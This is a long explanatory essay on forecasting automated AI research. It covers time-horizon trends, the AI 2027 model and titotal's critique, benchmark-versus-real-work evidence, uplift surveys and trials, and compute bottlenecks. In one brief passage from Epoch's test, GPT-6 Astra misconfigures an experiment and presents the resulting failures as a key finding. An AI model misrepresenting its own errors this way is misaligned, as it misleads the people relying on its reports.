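Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. If the doubling time shrinks, growth is superexponential, and the line bends upward on a chart that shows exponential growth as straight. The April 2025 model gave 45% of its weight to a curve in which each doubling requires a 10% smaller increase in effective compute than the last. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The model also included a separate speedup from AIs helping with AI research, so even the version that the group called exponential sped up over time.

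The main argument for superexponential growth starts from the premise that an AI able to match human experts at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall below the required threshold. Kwa and colleagues made this point themselves. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if people can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the doubling time must shorten at some stage, though not necessarily soon. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland allows that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the horizon becomes infinite, but he thinks it more likely that the doubling time starts to shorten early and does so gradually.

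Lifland also argues that moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, and knowing one software library helps little with the next. If tasks already took a thousand years, doubling their length would mostly take skill at planning, dividing up work, and noticing mistakes. An AI can use these skills repeatedly within the same project, so he expects progress on long tasks to come in bigger jumps. From his own coding experience, he guesses that the effect becomes substantial once tasks take somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

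He estimated the difficulty of various jumps in task length without checking what his answers implied for the model. By those estimates, each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He settled on 8% throughout for the group's next model, which would shorten the 36 months in the example above to 26.

Growth in task length could instead slow. AIs learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials and worked solutions for an afternoon's task than for a year's project. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledged that the faster growth since 2024 might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, in which case growth would slow once companies had made the easy improvements.

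### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Among other things, titotal objected that the group had relied heavily on a particular curve with little argument for it, and that the curve behaves oddly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings take a finite time, equal to the first doubling time divided by 0.1. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months no matter where it starts. Even if current AIs could only do tasks of 15 nanoseconds, not 15 minutes, the model would still predict a superhuman coder within four years.

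The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since such a weak AI would be much earlier on the curve, where doublings are slow. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but it also means that the forecast depends heavily on knowing how far along the curve today's AIs are. Lengthening the first doubling from 4.5 months to 5.5 delays the date when the horizon becomes infinite by ten months.

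titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it reproduced the past. The superexponential version fitted METR's earlier readings badly, and it implied that AI had already sped up research by much more than the authors themselves believed. The cause was a bug in the code that estimated how much AI helps with research between now and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Fixing it moved the median nine months later and made the superexponential version fit the past much better. Lifland puts the better fit down to luck, as nobody had tested it before publication.

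Further corrections followed, some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and the group paid each critic $500. With Lifland's settings, the median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call changes of this size normal in a young field. They may be right, but the predicted wait almost doubled, from 28 months after publication to 55, which is a large change to result from bugs and unfinished details in such a widely read forecast.

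The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. titotal drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible justification. Some reached the required horizon within a year or so, and one never did. The authors liked that part and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. They agree that the recent speedup is weak evidence for a curve that keeps steepening, since a single switch to a faster constant rate would look the same.

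They disagree with titotal's advice against basing life decisions on models like theirs. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over a whole career. Someone who ignores AI timelines when making that choice is in effect assuming they are long.

METR's measurements have not settled whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. In December 2025 the authors estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 to 6 months, and within four months they had lowered that estimate to about four. But a constant four-month doubling time fits the measurements up to early 2026 about as well as a steepening curve does. Lifland expects the steepening to become obvious at horizons of weeks to months, but METR's test stopped giving reliable measurements at 16 hours.

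### Whether high scores mean useful work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to extrapolating from benchmarks at all, because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They argue that tests reward knowledge and answers that are easy to check, while much professional work is hard to put into a standard test. An AI may do very well on the bar exam, for example, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

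METR's own research supports part of this. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel, had to happen in real time, or drew on a limited resource. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each extra point, the AIs' success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict.

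The people who set the times also knew less about the work than an employee would. When Kwa and colleagues took real problems from METR's own software, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AIs' results matched the contractors' times. A 12-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

AI 2027 accepts that there is a gap between tests and real work but treats it as smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. It allows for the gap by requiring a very long horizon. Kokotajlo wants a horizon of a year before he will call an AI an automated coder (AC), although few coding jobs at an AI company take one engineer that long. Requiring a year when a month might seem enough adds three and a half doublings, or about 14 months at the current pace. Similarly, if real work is ten times as demanding as METR's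 tasks, automation comes 13 months later than a literal reading of the chart suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore justifies forecasts that run to decades only if AI improves much more slowly at messy work than at tidy work, rather than just performing worse at it. Kwa and colleagues looked for this difference in progress and didn't find it. Between 2023 and 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both messier and tidier tasks. But even their messiest tasks were tidier than writing a research paper, so the result doesn't show how fast AI is improving at the kind of work that the dispute is mainly about.

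Software is a good place to check whether test results predict real work, because project maintainers routinely decide whether a change is good enough to merge. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. On 18 tasks from real open-source projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge as it stood. It often lacked proper tests of its own or fell short of the project's quality standards. Current models are far better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the zero is out of date, but the result shows that an agent can pass tests far more often than it produces usable work.

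### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tested AIs more directly by giving them its own work. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, first gave AIs a set of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The AI has to gather the context and use the tools the job requires, and people grade its work against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an AI.

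In the October round, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, since Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. They also warn that a score of 65% may not mean the AIs are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, the AIs could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

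In one serious mistake, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks, and again none met the standard of an acceptable Epoch employee. Much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short, although they were the two top scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks.

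Still, the result slightly understates what AIs can do, because if a trial drops each task once AIs can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

### Other tests of paid and office work

Some tests built from other people's jobs give much lower scores. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. When the test came out, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has since risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers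 AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks in which an AI works from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 also did best on this test, but it met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks.

When an AI must meet every criterion to pass a task, its score can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly. If a task has 20 criteria and an AI meets each one 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 on about 3% of its attempts. If it meets each one 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 on 36% of its attempts. So a score of 3% could mean that AI is a long way from being useful for the task, or that it is only one or two good models away.

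AI is also improving at work outside programming. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech, collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers of how well AI did text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found that performance was high and improving rapidly across a wide range of the more than 3,000 tasks covered. They saw little sign of AI suddenly mastering small groups of tasks, which they contrast with METR's findings. Text-based tasks are the part of a job that suits AI best, so these results are better evidence of how broad the improvement is than of how soon an AI could take over an entire job.

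METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR's researchers asked AIs to design new AI evaluations and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of the designs useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

AIs might keep improving faster on METR's older tasks than on these because of how companies train them. Companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's older tasks also had to be ones that a computer could check, so they are close to what companies can train on most easily. Most of an AC's work is similar, since a computer can check whether code runs. But a SAR also has to be good at choosing research directions, which a computer can't check in the same way. A long horizon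 on METR's chart is therefore better evidence that an AC is near than that a SAR will soon follow.

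## How much AI speeds up programmers and researchers

Uplift is how much faster people work with AI. Test scores don't measure it, because an AI that fails a task on its own may still save a person hours, and an AI that succeeds may save no time if the person has to check every line. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given uplift more weight than time horizons or revenue when forecasting the AC, because it considers the uplift an AC would provide easier to estimate than the length of task an AC should be able to do. But the forecast also depends on current uplift, and estimates for 2026 range from about 1.3x to 12x.

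### What counts as uplift

Uplift compares the same work, done to the same standard, with and without AI:

uplift = time without AI ÷ time with AI

Many studies report the percentage change in time instead of the uplift. A 50% cut in time is an uplift of 2x, a 75% cut is 4x, and 12x requires a cut of 92%. If a task takes 19% longer with AI, the uplift is 0.84x.

AI usually speeds up coding more than it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and nothing else changes, the same work takes 55% of a week, an uplift of 1.8x. Even instantaneous coding would raise the uplift only to 2x. A researcher's report of a 10x uplift may therefore be accurate for one afternoon's work but too high for their research overall.

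People also start doing different work when AI makes code quick to write, such as building dashboards and running extra checks that they would never have bothered with by hand. If a researcher counts such a task as ten hours saved, when it was worth perhaps half an hour, the reported uplift will be far larger than the gain in useful output.

Cotra compares 10x uplift to living in a time warp, with ten days for every day that passes outside. By this definition, a researcher with 10x uplift gets more done than a team of ten, because ten people have to divide up the work, explain things to each other and wait for each other's results.

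Finally, uplift is larger than the resulting speedup in AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of "at least a 1.5x speedup" from the documentation of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That estimate is for AI progress, so it can't be compared with a 1.5x speedup in a programmer's work.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

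AI made programmers slower in the most rigorous study of the question, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR ran this randomized trial between February and June 2025, paying $150 an hour to 16 developers who worked regularly on large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

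In METR's trial, each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Setting the tasks first matters because earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished changes, both of which AI can increase by making code wordier or splitting one change into several.

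The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

| | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.6x |
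| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.6x |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1.3x |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the result runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence of some slowdown but poor evidence of its size. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labeling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. They could not completely rule out that the experiment itself had affected the result, but the slowdown persisted when they analyzed the data in different ways.

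The setting was hard for AI. The developers knew their code very well, so they had much less to gain from a tool that makes up for not knowing it, and their projects had strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would not help in the same setting.

The measured uplift of 0.84x is now badly out of date, but the gap between it and the developers' own estimate still matters. Just after doing the work, they thought AI had given them an uplift of 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured figure. Nearly all the higher estimates since then rely on people making the same kind of judgment.

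### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its February update (METR, 2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. AI cut task times by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). These are speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect.

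METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. More developers were turning the study down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

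In an invented example, a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI speeds up by 1.05x and one 20-hour task that takes two hours with AI. All eleven tasks would take 40 hours by hand and about 21 with AI, an uplift of 1.9x. If he withholds the long task from the study, the study measures only 1.05x. But if he would never have spent 20 hours on it by hand, 1.9x overstates what he gained.

METR also reports that some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long each task took. Others said the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of documentation or tests, depended on whether they could use AI, which completion times would not show. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

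*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes the data and finds a speedup of 6% overall, and between 5% and 25% depending on the kind of task and developer. Even assumptions chosen to favor high speedups raise the overall figure to only about 20%, or 1.2x. However, a reanalysis can reweight only the tasks that developers submitted, so it can't account for developers and tasks missing from the experiment. METR thinks only a minority are missing, which limits the bias for typical programmers. But the missing developers are the heaviest users of AI, and they resemble the staff of an AI company more than the remaining participants do.

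### What staff at AI companies report

Anthropic's employee surveys give much higher numbers. According to the AI Futures Project, the coding uplift that staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The 4x figure, from an April 2026 survey, is a geometric mean, which keeps a few very large answers from dominating. Such answers can matter a lot in this kind of survey. In an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy AI users, the median answer was 2x and the ordinary mean was over 3x, according to a critic's summary that wunan passed on in *wunan's shortform*. The critic suspected that the answers were inflated.

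The earliest survey figures are close to what METR measured. Anthropic's 1.25x dates from around September 2025, during METR's second study, which eventually estimated a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x. The large disagreements are about 2026, after both METR experiments, when the models were much stronger and the evidence was mostly people's impressions.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey of model use in arguing that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey did little to support it, because the sample was small, the wording was problematic and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. Flaws like these make a survey poor evidence whether it shows high or low uplift.

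The highest reported speedup, 12x in October 2026, comes from Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence in its November report. The results may be inflated because colleagues can see each other's reactions and people who got nothing from the model have little reason to respond. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple also inflates the answers, since people who say "12x" would probably not claim to be 1,100% more productive.

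He gives himself as an example. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a 5x speedup. If asked about his productivity just then, he might have answered 5x, although he knows that single burst of work was not typical.

Developers in METR's 2025 trial overstated their uplift by a factor of 1.5. Correcting the 12x figure for the same bias still leaves 8x. But those developers were judging a modest change on tasks they knew well. Somebody who has not programmed by hand for months has to imagine how long the work would have taken, so their error could easily be larger.

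### Counting agents, code and experiments

Companies can also measure what their researchers do instead of asking for their opinions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

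However, an agent-day is less valuable than a human day. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that more code and experiments would not speed up progress proportionally, because the hardest work to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

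A November follow-up with the same main title has newer counts. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that lines of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. He doubts that lines of code reliably measure productivity, and sees the data as a reason to doubt that AI has sped up Anthropic's research as much as METR concluded.

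In a standard formula from economics, output grows with the square root of the amount of code if code and everything else matter equally and each can partly substitute for the other. By this rough estimate, eight times as much code raises output 2.8x (√8). If half of the code is padding or barely useful, useful code has grown only fourfold and the uplift is 2x. The number of experiments has stayed flat, which suggests that useful code has grown considerably less than total code, since running experiments is one of the main reasons researchers write code.

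### What researchers would give up to keep their AI

Surveys can also avoid asking for a multiple by asking what people would give up for better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up, includes such a question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

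Tadepalli earlier used a 7x uplift to show how AI could account for Anthropic's acceleration. He changed his mind after working out what trades it implied. If AI made every researcher 7x faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute (the computing power for testing ideas) rather than give up frontier AI. He thinks its researchers would reject both trades. By the same conversion, OpenAI's answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3x.

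His percentages match two assumptions. One is that a team's effective speed grows with the square root of its headcount, because people get in each other's way. Making everyone 7x faster is then worth 49 times as many people, so a company could keep one researcher in 49, or 2%, and break even. The other concerns how speed trades off against chips:

research output ∝ (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

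Under this formula, 7x the speed makes up for losing about 91% of the compute. Applying both assumptions to other levels of uplift gives these break-even trades.

| Uplift | Share of researchers a company would give up | Share of experiment compute it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 41% | 27% |
| 2x | 75% | 57% |
| 4x | 94% | 82% |
| 7x | 98% | 91% |
| 12x | 99% | 95% |

The square root is a guess about how output grows with headcount, but changing it doesn't justify the high estimates. Even if ten people always did ten times the work of one, giving up 40% of headcount would imply an uplift of only 1.7x.

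The choice of GPT-5.2 as the baseline matters more. OpenAI's researchers were estimating the improvement since December 2025, whereas uplift compares AI with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5x faster, a further 1.3x brings the total to about 2x. For the total to be 7x, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to provide more than 5x, which is hard to believe, since Anthropic's staff reported only 4x for coding the following April. OpenAI's answers therefore fit a total of perhaps 1.6x to 2.6x, if GPT-5.2 gave between 1.25x and 2x.

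A defender of the high figures could also question the formula for compute, which holds only if fast thinking can make up for missing chips at any scale. A team with a tenth of its chips might be unable to run the experiments it needs, however fast its members think. Researchers could then sensibly refuse to give up 91% of their compute even if AI had made them 7x faster. But if research depends that heavily on chips, a 7x uplift also speeds up progress less.

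Answers about hypothetical trades are self-reports too. A researcher may be reluctant to say how many colleagues AI is worth, and a team of five can't give up 98% of its headcount. The answers also come from OpenAI, while the 4x and 12x figures come from Anthropic, whose staff may use better models or use them more. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3x, but not much higher.

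Cotra works backward from results and reaches a very different number. She estimates that if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall pace, as METR's report suggests, its researchers probably need an uplift of about 10x by now. She calls the figure very uncertain but surprisingly close to the 12x from the polls. Her estimate depends on the assumption that AI uplift caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli disputes this and thinks extra experiment compute was about as important.

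### Extrapolating uplift to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's simple version of its uplift forecast extrapolates the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one. This gain doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an AC:

months to AC = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median inputs were a coding uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (the uplift minus 1). The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Uplift reaches 3x after five months, then 5x, 9x and 17x at five-month intervals, and passes 20x in May 2028.

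If uplift starts instead at the 1.2x that METR measured for its returning developers, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19. That takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and puts the AC in May 2029. If uplift is already 2x but the gain takes ten months to double, the AC arrives after 42 months, in early 2030.

| Current coding uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
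| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 12x | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |

The required uplift is the least troublesome input. The group's full model gives 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo prefers a slightly lower figure because AIs can get coding done by less efficient methods than humans use. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast. A more serious worry is that the trend may flatten before uplift reaches the required level. At 20x, people spend only 5% of the time they once needed. If specifying and checking the work still took 10% of the original time, uplift could never exceed 10x. The group's full model assumes that AIs will eventually be able to do all coding tasks, which would remove this limit.

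Forecasters disagree most about current uplift. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing METR's 1.04x, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, against the 4x from Anthropic's survey. He also considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for research labor as a whole. With a five-month doubling time, assuming 4x instead of 1.2x brings the AC forward by 20 months. The 12x from the Slack polls would put it only a few months away, but that number doesn't strictly belong in this formula because the polls covered all of people's work, not just coding.

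An error in the doubling time can shift the forecast even more, because it affects every remaining doubling. Halving the current gain from 1 to 0.5 adds five months to Kokotajlo's forecast, while halving the rate of growth adds 21. The best evidence on that rate is again Anthropic's surveys. A rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months multiplies the gain by 12, which is a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities, and then to five because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgment he respects, thought growth was slower.

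He argues that staff exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless it has been getting worse. That is true if people always exaggerate the gain in the same proportion. But if they exaggerate the whole multiple, as the developers in METR's trial did by a factor of 1.5, then the reported 1.25x and 4x are really 0.84x and 2.7x. The gain would have started below zero, so it would have no doubling time. If they exaggerated by a factor of 1.2, the real figures would be 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain would have doubled nearly six times in seven months. Small errors in the early surveys can therefore greatly change the calculated growth rate.

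Later measurements will be less sensitive to this problem, since a coding uplift of 3x or 5x is much easier to distinguish from no uplift than one of 1.25x. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply an uplift of 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, and 12x only in January 2028. If Anthropic's programmers were working 12x faster in October 2026, the company was more than a year ahead of his forecast.

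## Why faster researchers do not bring equally fast progress

If AI lets every researcher at a company work ten times as fast, the company's models will still improve much less than ten times as fast. Forecasters with later medians point to research steps that AI does not speed up, the limited supply of chips for experiments, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forecasters with earlier medians mostly accept that these constraints exist, and the AI Futures Project includes them in its model. The two groups disagree about how much the constraints slow progress and whether AI will improve quickly enough to overcome them.

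### Steps that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where engineers use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In research, p is the share of the original time spent on tasks AI can help with, and s is how many times faster AI makes those tasks. If AI speeds up tasks that took 90% of the time by a factor of 30, the whole job goes 7.7 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the whole job at most 10 times faster, because the remaining tasks would still take 10% of the original time.

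Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, applied this law to the *AI 2027* scenario. The law matters most late in the scenario, when a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes about a week, a speedup of 52x. If research still involved the same steps, everything AI could not speed up would have to fit into less than 2% of the original time. Waiting for training runs to finish could easily take up all of that time.

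Researchers disagree about which slow step will matter most. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He expects good ideas to become the scarce resource, and he doubts that easier tinkering will make the models dramatically different. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so having much more thinking available would not speed up research enormously.

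Amdahl's law is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people go on doing the same mix of tasks. In a July note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) used the general form of the more forgiving square-root rule for lines of code:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spend coding. If β is one half and AI makes coding ten times faster while nothing else changes, output rises 3.2x (√10). Amdahl's law gives 1.8x for the same case. The first figure is higher because researchers with plentiful code can use it to replace some of their other work. For example, they can test five designs instead of spending a day deciding which is best.

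*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. In this model, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. By Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 10% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 10x to 100x. The maximum speedup from today's AI is therefore a poor guide to the maximum from its successors. But the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which would still be limited even if a SAR could do every human step.

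### How labor and compute combine

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, which gives the output that a company gets from its inputs. For AI research the inputs are labor (L), which includes work by AIs, and experiment compute (K):

R = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. More exactly, if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises its compute per worker by σ percent. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and METR's formula for coding has the same form.

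Suppose labor and compute have equal weights and the stock of chips stays fixed. The table shows how much research output rises when labor grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor up 10x | Labor up 100x | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | no limit |

Labor and compute are complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so the fixed stock of chips limits output. At 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could at most double output. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labor can make up for missing chips indefinitely. Researchers might do this by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early, or choosing more carefully which to run.

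The results range only from 1.8x to 4.3x with ten times the labor, but from 2x to 30x with a hundred times. Results in the narrower range would be hard to tell apart with the rough data available, so measurements of today's modest speedups are poor evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### Attempts to estimate the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) directly estimates how easily AI companies can substitute labor for compute. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make labor an excellent substitute for compute.

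They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. As the price of a unit of compute fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which makes compute look like a good substitute for people. But the cost of one experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages, and companies did not respond by using more people and fewer such experiments. Counting experiments instead of units of compute therefore suggests that researchers cannot do without them.

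Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

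Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a later review, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The review suggests that companies could randomly give some teams more labor or more compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

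Elasticity estimates from other industries are mostly below 1. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a maximum speedup of about 6x if AI research works the same way. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites economic estimates that imply maximum speedups between about 2x and 100x. It argues that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because AI researchers can run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

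Economic estimates also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, whereas AI could provide smarter and faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and the median answer was sixfold. If that is right, human talent alone could reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate, and AI much better than any human would presumably speed up progress further. However, the survey is weak evidence about superhuman labor because it rests on guesses by only eight people.

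Forethought also argues against treating frontier experiments as essential. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require such experiments, but weaker evidence about a single company, which may have kept up its number of large experiments by spending more.

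### Ideas that get harder to find

Even a company with plenty of labor and compute has to contend with diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Most models of AI progress describe this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for innovation in general:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the training compute needed to reach the same ability. R is again research output, and θ sets the overall scale. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate or obstruct each other's work. φ describes how past progress affects new progress, and a value below 1 means each further percentage gain is harder than the last.

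The return to research, r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), combines these effects. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort of the one before, and if r is 2, it takes 1.4 times as much.

When r is 1, a company that suddenly doubles its research effort speeds up for a while and then slows down again. Its algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been, a lead of less than eight months if they normally improve threefold a year. To sustain a faster pace, the company has to keep its research effort growing faster too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which would put r at 2.1.

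### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

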